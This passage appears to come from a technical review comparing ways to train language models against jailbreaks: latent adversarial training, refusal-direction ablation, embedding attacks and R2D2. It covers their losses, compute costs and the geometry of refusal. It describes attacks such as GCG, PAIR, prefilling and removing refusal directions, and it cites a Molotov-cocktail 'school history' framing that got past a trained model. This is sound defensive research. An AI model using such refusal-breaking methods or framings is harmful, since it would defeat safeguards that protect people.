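To train models to resist jailbreaks, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb activations at layers 8, 16, 24 and 30. They optimize the four perturbations together but limit the length of each one separately. The perturbation at layer 8 also affects the activations at layer 16. Perturbing several layers usually worked better than perturbing one, and they chose four roughly evenly spaced layers as a rule of thumb. LATPC subtracts its masked mean difference at the same four layers of Llama 3 8B, so the two methods differ there mainly in how they obtain the perturbation.

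A limit on a perturbation's L2 length treats every direction alike, but activations vary much more along some directions than others, so a step within the limit can still fall far outside the normal range in some directions. Casper and colleagues rescaled the distance to account for this and saw no clear difference. Sheshadri and colleagues tried something similar when training a model to forget the Harry Potter books, and the model forgot less but also lost less general ability. Neither test concerned refusal, so it remains unclear whether a limit that accounts for this variation would help there.

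The loss on harmless requests protects ordinary behavior. It comes in two versions, both using UltraChat, a large collection of general conversations. For Llama 2, the researchers trained the model on the answers in the dataset. For Llama 3, they penalized the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new model's word probabilities have moved from the original model's:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{benign}}=\mathrm{KL}\big[f_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)\,\big\|\,f_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big],$$

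where $\theta_0$ is the original weights. They found that this generally worked better. Their explanation is that a capable model may get worse by imitating a dataset whose answers are poorer than its own, while the KL penalty only asks it to keep answering as it did.

Neither version perturbs the harmless prompts, so the model could learn to refuse whenever its activations look perturbed, as it could in ReFAT. This shortcut is harder to learn here because the perturbation differs for each prompt, but the losses don't rule it out.

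### The same idea at the embeddings

The embedding attacks of Xhonneux and colleagues, who call their method continuous adversarial training, are also targeted. In each search step, every coordinate moves by the same amount $\alpha$, and the gradient determines only whether it goes up or down:

$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_\delta\log f_\theta(\tilde y\mid x+\delta)\big).$$

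Each token has its own limit, between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model.

The methods also differ in how they make harmful answers less likely. Let $p$ be the probability of a harmful answer. Sheshadri and colleagues minimize $-\log(1-p)$, whose slope with respect to $\log p$ is $p/(1-p)$. This slope is 1 when $p=0.5$ but about 0.01 when $p=0.01$, so the loss has little effect once the answer is unlikely. Xhonneux and colleagues minimize $\log p$, whose slope is always 1. This loss would keep lowering the probability of answers that are already very unlikely, so they nearly turn it off below a cutoff. They also tried $-\log(1-p)$ but could not find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful. Since Sheshadri and colleagues used it successfully, its effect must depend on the rest of the setup.

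A second version of the embedding method, called CAPO, needs no harmless data. It trains the model to prefer the refusal over the harmful answer by a fixed amount more than the original model does, which discourages the model from changing more than necessary.

### How the first targeted models performed

Sheshadri and colleagues published their results in 2024, with a journal version in 2025. They compared the original Llama 3 8B chat model with two versions fine-tuned on the same pairs of answers. One received only refusal training, without perturbations. The other was trained with perturbations to both the embeddings and the four hidden layers. The figures for the fine-tuned versions are averages over three runs.

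| Test | Original model | Refusal training only | Embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request, ASR | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR, ASR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling, ASR | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| GCG, ASR | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG, ASR | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU, accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

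A many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

Prefilling success fell from 48.8% to 6.8% and GCG success from 19.7% to 0.9%, while MMLU dropped 2.5 points. But refusal training alone accounts for about 84% of both reductions in attack success. Adding the perturbations roughly halved the remaining prefilling success rate and cut the remaining GCG rate by about three-quarters. They made the clearest difference against PAIR, where refusal training alone had made the model slightly more vulnerable. Prefilling success fell even though the perturbations were never applied to the answer's tokens and the training data contained no harmful openings like those in DeepRefusal.

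It is unknown how much of this further improvement came from attacking the hidden layers, because no Llama 3 model was trained with embedding attacks alone. For Llama 2 7B, training with embedding attacks alone reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 27.7% to 4.3% and of GCG attacks from 16.8% to 1.9%. Adding latent attacks gave the best average robustness, but there was little room left for improvement.

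The absolute figures in the table depend heavily on the judge, which here is StrongReject, built on GPT-4o. The researchers checked some answers by hand and estimated that, in some cases, most of the successes were false positives. The HarmBench judge counted even more attacks as successful, putting GCG success against the original Llama 3 at 59.6% instead of 19.7%, though the methods compared similarly under both judges. The figure for harmless requests is also weak evidence about over-refusal, because GPT-4 wrote those requests to resemble the harmful ones in style, and the original model already answered them all. The researchers got past the trained model by asking about the history of Molotov cocktails, supposedly for school, and then asking how one is made.

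LAT is also hard to tune. Sheshadri and colleagues found that the dataset, the layers and the size of the perturbation all mattered, and they searched for a suitable size limit in every experiment. A later test may show the effect of less careful tuning. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses LAT as a baseline on four models and describes one recipe for all of them: 16 search steps, a length limit of 6.0, perturbations at the embeddings and layers 8, 16 and 24, and four weight updates for each perturbation.

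Assogba and colleagues report that LAT raised Qwen 2.5 7B's safety score (100 minus the average StrongReject score, as a percentage) from 53.3 to 79.5, while accuracy on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell only from 80.2% to 76.5%. On Llama 3.1 8B, safety rose from 67.5 to 99.8, but IFEval accuracy fell from 84.5% to 17.4%, and MMLU fell by 9.5 points. A limit on perturbation size that suits one model's activations may be far too large for another's. The training objective in their paper also has no term for harmless data, although they write that they followed the original procedure. If they did leave that term out, the omission could explain much of the damage. Their result shows that a LAT recipe can fail badly on a new model, but not that a carefully tuned one would.

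### Many shared directions, found by optimization

A targeted search needs a harmful answer for every training request, and it optimizes the perturbation to produce only that answer. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that this makes the training too narrow. Real jailbreaks may lead a model to answer in code, in character or in another language, while both targeted LAT and ablation mostly produce plain compliance. The criticism is fair for a single prompt at a single step, but over a whole training run targeted LAT uses a different answer for every request. However, in the version described above, one helpful chat model generated all the harmful answers, so they probably had much the same form.

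Their method learns $K=64$ directions at once and uses no harmful answers. Each direction $v_k$ has length one. The algorithm adds it, multiplied by a strength $\lambda$, to every token at layer 10 and measures how far this moves the activations at layer 20. It averages the movement over a batch $\mathcal H$ of eight harmful prompts:

$$c_k=\frac{1}{|\mathcal H|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal H}\Big[h_{20}\big(x;\,h_{10}+\lambda v_k\big)-h_{20}\big(x;\,h_{10}\big)\Big].$$

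The 64 average shifts form the columns of a matrix $C$. The inner search changes the directions to maximize the nuclear norm of this matrix, which is the sum of its singular values:

$$V^{*}=\arg\max_{\lVert v_k\rVert_2=1}\lVert C\rVert_*,\qquad \lVert C\rVert_*=\sum_i\sigma_i(C).$$

Singular values measure how far the columns extend along a set of perpendicular axes. If two directions have average shifts of length 3 that point the same way, the only nonzero singular value, and therefore the nuclear norm, is $3\sqrt2\approx4.24$. If the shifts are perpendicular, there are two singular values of 3 and the norm is 6. The search therefore favors large shifts that point in different directions. Because the shifts are averaged over prompts, each direction must also move the prompts consistently. A direction that moves half of them one way and half the opposite way has an average shift near zero.

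After ten search steps, the algorithm freezes the directions and makes 20 weight updates. The model learns to refuse harmful requests under all of these directions. It also learns to keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original model's, measured by KL divergence, while the same directions disturb its activations. This prevents the model from learning to refuse whenever its activations look disturbed, which targeted LAT does not prevent. The next round starts again from random directions.

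The nuclear norm doesn't measure harm or refusal, so a large shift at layer 20 could just produce nonsense. Chen and colleagues checked this by judging the model's answers during one search. With random directions, 17% of the answers passed their threshold for harmfulness. After two search steps 72% did, and the share then stayed between 62% and 72%. Different directions produced words typical of role-play, code and other languages. For harmful prompts, then, a large and consistent change in a chat model's later layers often means that the model switches from refusing to answering. The search still depends on choosing the right strength, since raising $\lambda$ beyond 15 on Qwen 2.5 7B made the answers more varied but less harmful.

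The method lies between ablation training and targeted LAT. Its directions apply to every prompt in a batch, as the refusal direction does, but it uses many of them and finds them by gradient descent. In the researchers' own benchmark, models trained this way resisted most attacks better than models trained with either of the other methods. On Qwen 2.5 7B, the directions worked best when the search used eight prompts at a time. With more prompts, it was harder to find directions that suited them all, and the trained model was less robust.

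Each group has suggested a method closer to the other's. Sheshadri and colleagues speculate that perturbations shared across prompts might better target the main mechanisms behind harmful answers and be easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues note that adding fixed directions reaches only activations close to the model's normal ones, and propose attacks that adapt to each input.

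## What each method costs to run

Most of the compute in training goes to forward passes, which run the model on an example, and backward passes, which compute gradients. Ordinary fine-tuning needs one of each per example. Ablation training adds a few forward passes to find the refusal direction, while latent adversarial training (LAT) adds a forward and a backward pass for every step of its search for a perturbation.

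### Counting the passes

Every four updates, ReFAT runs $n=32$ harmful and 32 harmless prompts through the model to recompute its direction. With a batch size of $B=32$ and $k=4$ updates between refreshes, the extra cost per training example is

$$\frac{2n}{kB}=\frac{64}{128}=0.5\ \text{forward passes}.$$

This matches the 1.5 forward passes and 1 backward pass that Yu and colleagues list for ReFAT. They list the same figures for Gemma 7B, but its batches of 8 would require two extra forward passes per example, for a total of 3. On the other models, the overhead is probably less than half a pass because the extra passes process only prompts. DeepRefusal needs no extra passes during training because its direction is fixed in advance.

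A search with $K$ steps adds $K$ forward and $K$ backward passes, and the weight update needs one more of each. For $K=10$, the total is 11 forward and 11 backward passes, which Yu and colleagues report for both LAT and embedding attacks. For R2D2, which trains against GCG suffixes, they report 2,566 forward and 6 backward passes. These numbers seem to come from Xhonneux and colleagues, who counted 10 forward and 10 backward passes for one of their own attacks, and 2,565 forward and 5 backward passes for one R2D2 attack. The R2D2 attack runs five GCG steps with 513 forward passes each, 512 of them to try candidate suffixes. The LAT figure is an estimate, since Yu and colleagues lacked the resources to train a LAT model and tested one that Sheshadri and colleagues had released.

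Yu and colleagues conclude that LAT takes 10 times as many total passes as ReFAT, and R2D2 takes 1,700 times as many. The ratios calculated from their own counts differ somewhat from these figures and also depend on how much compute a backward pass takes.

| How passes are weighted | ReFAT | LAT | R2D2 | LAT ÷ ReFAT | R2D2 ÷ ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All passes equal | 2.5 | 22 | 2,572 | 8.8 | 1,029 |
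| Forward passes only | 1.5 | 11 | 2,566 | 7.3 | 1,711 |
| Every backward pass counts double | 3.5 | 33 | 2,578 | 9.4 | 737 |
| Only the weight update's backward pass counts double | 3.5 | 23 | 2,573 | 6.6 | 735 |

The published 1,700 appears to count forward passes only. The 10 is a rounded-up version of 8.8 or 9.4.

A backward pass takes about twice as much compute as a forward pass when it computes gradients for all the weights as well as the activations. The search needs gradients only for the perturbation, and He et al. estimate that such a backward pass takes about as much compute as a forward pass. The last row is therefore the most realistic for full fine-tuning. With LoRA, which ReFAT uses, most weights are frozen, so the weight update's backward pass also takes only about as much compute as a forward pass. The first row is then the best approximation, and LAT takes about nine times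 as much compute as ReFAT per harmful example.

### Why the gap is smaller over a whole run

LAT searches for perturbations only on harmful examples, which make up about half of ReFAT's training data. On the same mix, LAT with ten search steps would average 6 forward and 6 backward passes per example, or 12 in total. This is 4.8 times ReFAT's average of 2.5.

With more harmless data, the search accounts for an even smaller share of the compute. Each update in Xhonneux and colleagues' embedding method uses 54 harmless and 8 harmful examples. Each harmful example needs two passes in the weight update, one for the refusal and one for the harmful answer, so an update without any attack would take 70 forward passes. The search adds 80, and the backward pass counts are the same. Attacking the model therefore makes this training take 2.1 times as much compute, although the compute for each attacked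 example increases many times over.

The gap is also smaller by He et al.'s accounting. Their version of LAT fine-tunes all the weights on both a clean and a perturbed copy of each example, so the search accounts for only about two-thirds of the computation. Even if the search took no computation, training would still need about a third of the current total.

Sheshadri and colleagues compare LAT with plain refusal training, not with ReFAT. They put LAT at 9 times as many passes as refusal training and R2D2 at 6,558 times as many. Attacking only the embeddings also takes 9 times as many. Attacking four hidden layers as well adds no passes because the search adjusts all the perturbations in the same ones.

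By these figures, LAT needs over 700 times fewer passes than R2D2, but in practice it used only about 36 times fewer GPU-hours. The researchers ran R2D2 on eight GPUs and LAT on one, and every run took less than 12 hours. R2D2 therefore used less than 96 GPU-hours, and LAT used about a 36th of that, or less than about 2.7.

Part of the discrepancy may come from the hardware. A GPU can process hundreds of GCG candidates in parallel without storing anything for a backward pass, while the steps of a LAT search must run one after another. Xhonneux and colleagues' count of 166 million passes for R2D2 also looks too high. They assume 2,000 updates, each with new GCG steps for 32 prompts, but Mazeika and colleagues describe 500 updates, each of which improves 8 prompts. With those settings, the same formula gives 10.6 million passes, about a sixteenth as many. If Sheshadri and colleagues ran R2D2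 with the original settings but counted passes as Xhonneux and colleagues did, the lower count alone would explain most of the difference between 700 and 36.

Measured times also suggest an overcount of R2D2's computation. Xhonneux and colleagues timed one R2D2 update at 1,568 seconds on a single A100, so 2,000 updates would take about 870 GPU-hours. The original run took 16 hours on eight A100s, or 128 GPU-hours. A variant of R2D2 used by He and colleagues prepares its attacks in a few rounds and reuses them, and they estimate that it needs only 5 to 22 times as much computation as LAT. R2D2's computation depends so much on the implementation that ratios in the hundreds or thousands are little help in estimating how much ablation training needs.

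The only published time for ablation training is from Xie and colleagues, who trained DeepRefusal on 6,500 examples in about 45 minutes on one A100. Each update of the embedding method took 3.2 seconds on the same type of GPU, so its 780 updates take about 42 minutes. This isn't a controlled comparison, because the embedding method stored its weights at 4-bit precision and cut sequences off at 256 tokens, but a method with a ten-step search can still finish about as quickly as one without a search.

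### Data, tuning and testing

Targeted LAT needs a harmful answer for every harmful request, while ReFAT needs only the refusal. To train R2D2 and the embedding method for comparison, Yu and colleagues had to add answers that an uncensored model had written for the same 5,000 requests. DeepRefusal lacks this advantage because it trains on the openings of harmful answers. Untargeted LAT needs no harmful answers and takes the same number of passes as targeted LAT, but Sheshadri and colleagues found it much weaker against prefilling and GCG.

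Ablation needs contrasting sets of harmful and harmless prompts, which ReFAT takes from its existing training data. DeepRefusal also has to test its candidate directions on separate validation prompts. For example, a model with 32 layers and five template tokens would have 160 candidates. Testing each on 64 prompts would take about 10,000 forward passes, compared with 13,000 forward and backward passes to train on 6,500 examples. The 45 minutes cover only the training, not this search. But a developer only has to search once per model and can reuse the direction in every later run.

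Both methods also have settings to tune. ReFAT doesn't require a limit on perturbation size, as LAT does, because the difference between the two averages determines how far the activations move. Yu and colleagues still tried four removal probabilities and four ranges of layers.

Each setting then has to be tested against attacks, which can take far more GPU time than the training. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), whose MixAT method combines attacks on text with attacks on embeddings, estimate that running GCG on 240 test prompts would take six days on one A100 for each model. That is 36 minutes per prompt, so even a 40-prompt test would take a day. Xhonneux and colleagues used at least 1,904 GPU-hours for their experiments, enough for about 2,700 training runs of 42 minutes.

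Faster attacks could reduce the compute needed for testing. In a small set of Gemma models, Xhonneux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 between the loss under embedding attacks and the loss under GCG. If that holds more widely, a developer could use embedding attacks to discard bad settings and run GCG only on the final candidates. This is riskier when comparing ablation with LAT, because the two kinds of training may not affect embedding attacks and GCG in the same way.

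### Making the search cheaper

The simplest way to reduce compute is to take fewer steps. Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with a single large step instead of ten, using the version of their method that needs no harmless data. One-step training needs 2 forward and 2 backward passes per harmful example, only 1.6 times ReFAT's total. GCG's success rate fell from 70% to 7.5% with one step and to 17.5% with ten. MMLU accuracy dropped by 2.5 points with one step and 1.4 with ten. They call the experiment preliminary, and it covers one small model, one attack and 40 prompts.

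Each perturbation can also be reused for several weight updates. With 16 search steps and four weight updates per perturbation, the LAT recipe from Assogba and colleagues adds 4 forward and 4 backward passes per update instead of 16 of each. The total is then four times ReFAT's.

He et al. (July 2026) reduce the computation needed for each pass. They freeze the model and train only a low-rank correction to its activations at one layer, with at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model. They also search for the perturbation on a copy of the model with a quarter of its MLP neurons removed, then apply it to the full model. They choose which neurons to keep by multiplying each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation and taking those with the largest totals.

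The comparison with LAT that fine-tunes all the weights used models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. An attack on these models succeeds if it flips a correct classification.

| Model | Computation saved per step | Time saved per step | Peak memory saved | GCG success, standard LAT | GCG success, cheaper version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16% | – | – | 2% | 15% |
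| Qwen 2.5 3B | 41% | 13% | 74% | 10% | 26% |
| Pythia 1.4B | 31% | 32% | 57% | 14% | 33% |

Computation falls by 29.6% on average, but by only 16% for the largest model, the only one of a size common in refusal experiments. Running time does not always fall in proportion. On Qwen, fixed overhead such as launching and synchronizing GPU operations offset much of the gain. The memory savings are more useful because training the 3-billion-parameter model takes 15 gigabytes instead of 56, so it can run on a much cheaper GPU.

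Pruning made all three models less robust. On Pythia, removing a quarter of the MLP neurons raised GCG success from 26% to 33%, but removing half raised it to 89%. He et al. expect the computational savings to carry over to models that generate text, but they haven't tested whether the robustness does. Even if it does, a saving of 16% to 41% would leave LAT needing far more compute than ablation. Taking fewer steps or reusing perturbations would narrow the gap much more.

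### When a tenfold difference matters

A single run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters takes about one GPU-hour with one method and perhaps three with the other. Both are negligible beside pretraining. ReFAT's training set contains at most 5.2 million tokens (10,150 examples of up to 512 tokens), a tiny fraction of the pretraining data for such a model, and ten times as many would still be a tiny fraction. A developer with the compute to pretrain a model has no reason to accept a weaker defense to save so little computation.

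Suppose a team trains 16 versions with different settings. Training takes 12 GPU-hours at 45 minutes per version, or 43 at 2.7 hours per version. Testing every version with GCG on 40 prompts would add 384 GPU-hours in either case, so the faster training method reduces total GPU time by less than a tenth, unless the team uses much faster tests.

Training compute matters more to academic groups working with larger models. Xhonneux and colleagues lacked the compute to try 70-billion-parameter models, and Sheshadri and colleagues stayed below 10 billion. Each pass through a 70-billion-parameter model takes about nine times as much computation as a pass through an 8-billion one, so a LAT run of 2.7 GPU-hours would grow to about a GPU-day, and the model would no longer fit on a single GPU for ordinary training. At that size, such a group might be able to run the experiment only with a method that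 needs less compute.

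## Whether removing one direction imitates the worst attack

Ablation training avoids the search in latent adversarial training (LAT), but this is of little use if the resulting attack is too easy to resist. Yu and colleagues justify the substitution with two claims. The first is that all jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal direction, so a model that refuses without this direction should resist them all. The second is that removing the direction does nearly as much damage as the worst perturbation a search could find. The first could be true even if the second is false, and ablation would then still prepare a model well for attackers who can only send it text.

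### What jailbreaks do to the refusal direction

To test the claim about jailbreaks, Yu and colleagues attacked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B with GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and human-written templates, using 400 HarmBench requests. For each attack $A$, they kept the prompts that succeeded and measured how far the attack had moved the average activation at the last token of the user's turn:

$$s_A^{(l)}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}h^{(l)}(A(x))-\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}h^{(l)}(x).$$

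$D$ contains the original requests, and $A(x)$ is the jailbreak version of request $x$. They then computed the cosine between this shift and the reversed refusal direction, $-r^{(l)}$. They had obtained the refusal direction from 500 harmful AdvBench instructions and 500 harmless Alpaca instructions. A cosine of 1 would mean that the attack moves the average activation exactly opposite to the refusal direction.

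All four attacks moved activations against the refusal direction in all but the earliest layers. The cosines were well above those for a control direction, which was the difference between the average activations of two random groups of the same prompts. Judging by the range of the plots, no cosine was much higher than about 0.5 for Llama and Mistral or 0.8 for Gemma.

These cosines are high for vectors with thousands of dimensions, but much of the shift still lies outside the refusal direction. The squared cosine gives the share of the shift's squared length that lies along that direction, which is 25% for a cosine of 0.5 and 64% for 0.8. The rest may be unrelated to refusal, since a role-play story also changes a prompt's topic, style and length. But it may also include changes that help the attack succeed.

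Averaging can also make the alignment look closer than it is for individual prompts. Suppose an attack moves two prompts by 3 against the refusal direction and by 4 perpendicular to it, with the perpendicular movements in opposite directions. Each prompt's total shift has a cosine of 0.6 with the reversed refusal direction, but the perpendicular movements cancel in the average, which has a cosine of 1. A separate search for each prompt could use these movements, while a shared direction computed from averages would miss them.

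Other evidence supports the link between this direction and jailbreak success. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) examines fixed vectors that developers add to a model's activations to change traits such as sycophancy. Across six models, the more strongly a vector opposed the refusal direction, the more it tended to raise attack success. Nobody designed these vectors to break refusal, so moving activations against the refusal direction seems to weaken a model's defenses even when the movement is unintended.

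### What happens when the direction is restored

Yu and colleagues also intervened directly. They ran the successful jailbreak prompts again but reset the component along the refusal direction to its average on the original harmful requests:

$$h'=h(A(x))-\hat r\hat r^{\top}h(A(x))+m\,\hat r,$$

where $m$ is that average. This sharply reduced the success of all four attacks on all three models, and Yu and colleagues conclude that it effectively disabled them. It is stronger evidence than the cosines because it shows that these attacks depend on a lowered refusal component.

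If restoring the refusal component brings back refusal, that doesn't show that the attack only lowered this component. The attack might first hide the signs of harm in other parts of the activations, causing the refusal component to fall, and restoring the component would still bring back refusal. Ablation leaves those other signs intact, so a jailbreak that hides them too would be harder to resist than anything in the model's training.

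Restoration might also stop attacks simply by forcing the model to refuse. Arditi and colleagues found that adding the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, and an intervention with that effect would block an attack whatever its mechanism. Yu and colleagues report some evidence against this. Their intervention barely changed scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions with graded answers. Llama's score went from 7.24 to 7.07 and Gemma's from 6.60 to 6.74, which couldn't happen if the models had refused most of the questions. However, the table with these scores labels the intervention as ablation, while the text describes it as restoration. If the label is right, the scores don't show whether restoration causes refusals. A simple control would be to restore the component on harmless requests and count the refusals.

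### What "worst case" means

The claim about worst-case perturbations needs a measure of damage. For a prompt with activation $h$, let

$$s(h)=\log f_\theta(y\mid h)-\log f_\theta(\tilde y\mid h),$$

where $y$ is a refusal and $\tilde y$ a harmful answer. The lower this score, the more the model favors the harmful answer. A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the score approximately in proportion to its gradient $g=\nabla_h s(h)$:

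$$s(h+\delta)\approx s(h)+g^{\top}\delta.$$

If the perturbation may have a length of at most $\epsilon$, the score falls furthest when $\delta$ points exactly against the gradient:

$$\delta^{*}=-\epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert},\qquad s(h+\delta^{*})-s(h)\approx-\epsilon\lVert g\rVert.$$

A perturbation of the same length against the refusal direction, $\delta=-\epsilon\hat r$, gives

$$s(h-\epsilon\hat r)-s(h)\approx-\epsilon\,\hat r^{\top}g=-\epsilon\lVert g\rVert\cos(\hat r,g).$$

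To first order, moving against the refusal direction achieves a fraction of the worst-case effect equal to the cosine between that direction and the gradient, so it matches the worst case only if the two are exactly aligned.

In the earlier two-dimensional example of a LAT search, the refusal direction was $(0.8,0.6)$ and the first gradient was $(0.6,0.8)$. Their cosine is 0.96, so a step against the refusal direction would have been 96% as effective as the best step. After that step, the gradient had changed to $(0,1)$ and its cosine with the refusal direction had fallen to 0.6. Ablation can't follow such changes as a search can, because it removes a fixed direction.

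Labunets measured something close to the cosine between the attack gradient and the refusal direction in OLMo 2 1B. He applied a small weight update to make the first token of a refusal more likely and recorded how the activations at layer 7 changed. Over seven sets of prompts, the main axis of these changes had an average cosine of 0.56 with the refusal direction. Updates toward harmful answers or random English words moved the activations the opposite way along roughly the same axis. If the attack gradient lined up equally well with the refusal direction, ablation would have 56% of the worst-case effect per unit of length. But Labunets measured activation changes caused by weight updates, and these can point in a different direction from the gradient with respect to the activations.

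The first-order argument also holds only for small perturbations. Ablation makes large ones, and the gradient at the starting point becomes a poor guide over that distance. The refusal direction connects the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, so it may work better at that distance than its cosine similarity with the gradient suggests. A fair comparison would test it against a multi-step search with the same limit on perturbation length.

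### Why beating random vectors proves little

Yu and colleagues compared the refusal direction with random vectors. For each HarmBench request that a model refused, they tested 100 unit vectors, each added to the residual stream at all layers. One was the refusal direction from a particular layer, and the other 99 were random. They ranked the vectors by their effect on a safety score and averaged the refusal direction's rank over the requests. Refusal directions from the last few layers ranked near the most damaging, and Yu and colleagues conclude that ablation approximates the worst case.

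This result covers only some of the directions that ReFAT removes, because ReFAT intervenes in about three-quarters of the layers. A direction from a middle layer might not control refusal when it is added at every other layer. This design may explain some of the weaker ranks, but even the best possible rank would be weak evidence.

In $d$ dimensions, the squared cosines between a random vector and $d$ perpendicular axes add up to 1, so each averages $1/d$. Llama 3 8B has a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, which makes the typical size of a random cosine

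$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4096}}=\frac{1}{64}\approx0.016.$$

The largest of 99 such cosines is typically about 2.5 times this, or 0.04, and even the largest of a million would be about 0.08. Measurements in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) fit this calculation: the cosines between random control vectors and the directions for refusal and persona were all below 0.05 in absolute value. The cosine between a persona vector and the refusal direction was larger in magnitude, at −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen.

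The refusal direction therefore needs a cosine of only slightly more than 0.04 with the gradient to beat 99 random vectors. To first order, a direction that ranks first could have anywhere from about 4% to 100% of the worst-case effect. Adding more random vectors wouldn't make the test much harder, because the chance that one has a cosine of 0.5 or more is below one in $10^{250}$. The test doesn't include a perturbation found by gradient descent, which can find a much better direction in a few steps.

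The formulas in the paper also don't match their stated meaning. The safety score is

$$z=\frac{\log p(\text{refusal})}{\log p(\text{harmful answer})},$$

and a high value supposedly means that the model is safe. But the logarithm of a probability below 1 is negative. If the two log-probabilities are −10 and −40, the score is 0.25. If the refusal then becomes more likely and its log-probability rises to −5, the score falls to 0.125. The score printed in the paper therefore goes down as the model becomes safer. The logarithm of the ratio, $\log p(\text{refusal})-\log p(\text{harmful answer})$, would rise from 30 to 35, as intended. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) uses a similar measure, the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of not refusing.

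The ranking formula also adds the refusal direction, although ablation removes it. Adding the direction should make the model refuse more, which lowers the printed score, and low scores are ranked as more damaging, so the two errors cancel in the ranking. Read literally, though, a top rank would mean that adding the direction strengthens refusal more than adding random vectors does, the opposite of the intended claim. Yu and colleagues kept both formulas in the version published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. Their code may have computed the right quantities, but this can't be confirmed from the paper alone. ReFAT's training loss doesn't use the score, so the errors affect only the argument for the method.

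In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to find one direction for all prompts, which provides a better comparison for part of the question. They optimized the direction so that removing it would make the model answer harmful requests and adding it would make the model refuse harmless ones, with a KL penalty to discourage other changes. On Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, removing this direction broke refusal about as well as removing the difference-in-means direction. Subtracting it at a single layer worked better on average. It also caused about 40% less loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods.

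Among directions shared by all prompts, the one computed from averages is close to the best this search could find for breaking an ordinary chat model by ablation. This result supports Yu and colleagues' choice of direction better than their own ranking does. It leaves open how much more damage a perturbation optimized for each prompt could do.

### How much more freedom a search has

A refusal direction has thousands of coordinates, but ablation training doesn't optimize any of them against the current prompt. In targeted LAT, every coordinate at every attacked token and layer is free to change. For a 50-token prompt to Llama 3 8B, the difference looks like this:

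| | ReFAT | Targeted LAT |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | One per layer, shared by all harmful prompts in the batch | Separate for each prompt, token and layer |
| Size | Set by the mean difference or by the prompt's own refusal component | Set by the search, up to a limit |
| Layers | 8 to 32 | 8, 16, 24 and 30 |
| Numbers optimized for this prompt | 0 | 50 × 4 × 4,096 = 819,200 |

Whether ReFAT projects or subtracts, it can't concentrate the change on the token or layer where a particular refusal is weakest.

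A search over 819,200 free numbers can more easily produce perturbations that no text could cause, a problem Casper and colleagues tried to limit. Ablation at least moves activations in a direction that successful jailbreaks share. The search's additional freedom is useful only if refusal can also fail in other ways that a real prompt could exploit.

### More than one direction can control refusal

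Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for sets of perpendicular vectors $b_1,\dots,b_N$ such that every combination

$$r=\lambda_1b_1+\dots+\lambda_Nb_N,\qquad \lambda_i\ge0,$$

works as a refusal direction, as long as at least one $\lambda_i$ is above zero. Geometrically, these combinations form a cone. All the models they tested had such cones with up to five dimensions. They tested each cone by drawing 256 directions from it and removing them one at a time. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions became much less effective, though less so in larger Qwen models.

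Different directions also seem to work on different prompts. In Gemma 2 2B, the researchers drew several directions from a four-dimensional cone and kept the most effective one for each prompt. With a few attempts, this broke more refusals than removing a single direction and sampling the same number of answers. Choosing a direction for each prompt is a very limited form of what LAT does.

Perpendicular directions do not necessarily represent separate mechanisms. When the researchers removed one refusal direction, a perpendicular one also became weaker in later layers. They therefore searched for directions that barely affected one another at any layer, and found several. Removing any one of them broke refusal more often than removing random vectors, although the success rate declined as the researchers found more. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together broke refusal more often than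 removing the difference-in-means direction. Removing several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not produce this gain. ReFAT removes a separate difference-in-means direction at each layer, so its vectors may all target one mechanism.

Text can affect at least one of the other mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues optimized GCG suffixes both to produce a compliant answer and to suppress a refusal direction independent of the usual one. The suffixes greatly weakened this direction in the activations and succeeded on 36% of requests, about as often as removing the direction itself did. This result is the most direct challenge to the claim that all jailbreaks work through the same direction, but it isn't conclusive because the paper doesn't report whether the suffixes also suppressed the usual direction.

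Wollschläger and colleagues may also have missed some mechanisms, because they trained every new direction toward the same harmful answers, which they had generated by removing the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that more varied answers might reveal further mechanisms.

One reply is that the different directions have much the same effect. In Gemma 2 9B, the 11 directions in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* have typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs are close to perpendicular. Yet when any of them was added at the strength used in the main comparison, Gemma refused 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. The choice of direction mainly changed how Gemma refused, for example with a safety warning or a request for more detail. The researchers attribute the similar refusal rates to a core of internal features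 that the different types of refusal share.

The reply is less convincing for removal, the operation that ablation training uses. The same researchers removed each direction and counted how many requests the model stopped refusing. They also tried a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 types.

| Direction removed | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety refusals | 1.8% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
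| Best direction for a single type | 14.1% | 39.1% | 73.5% |
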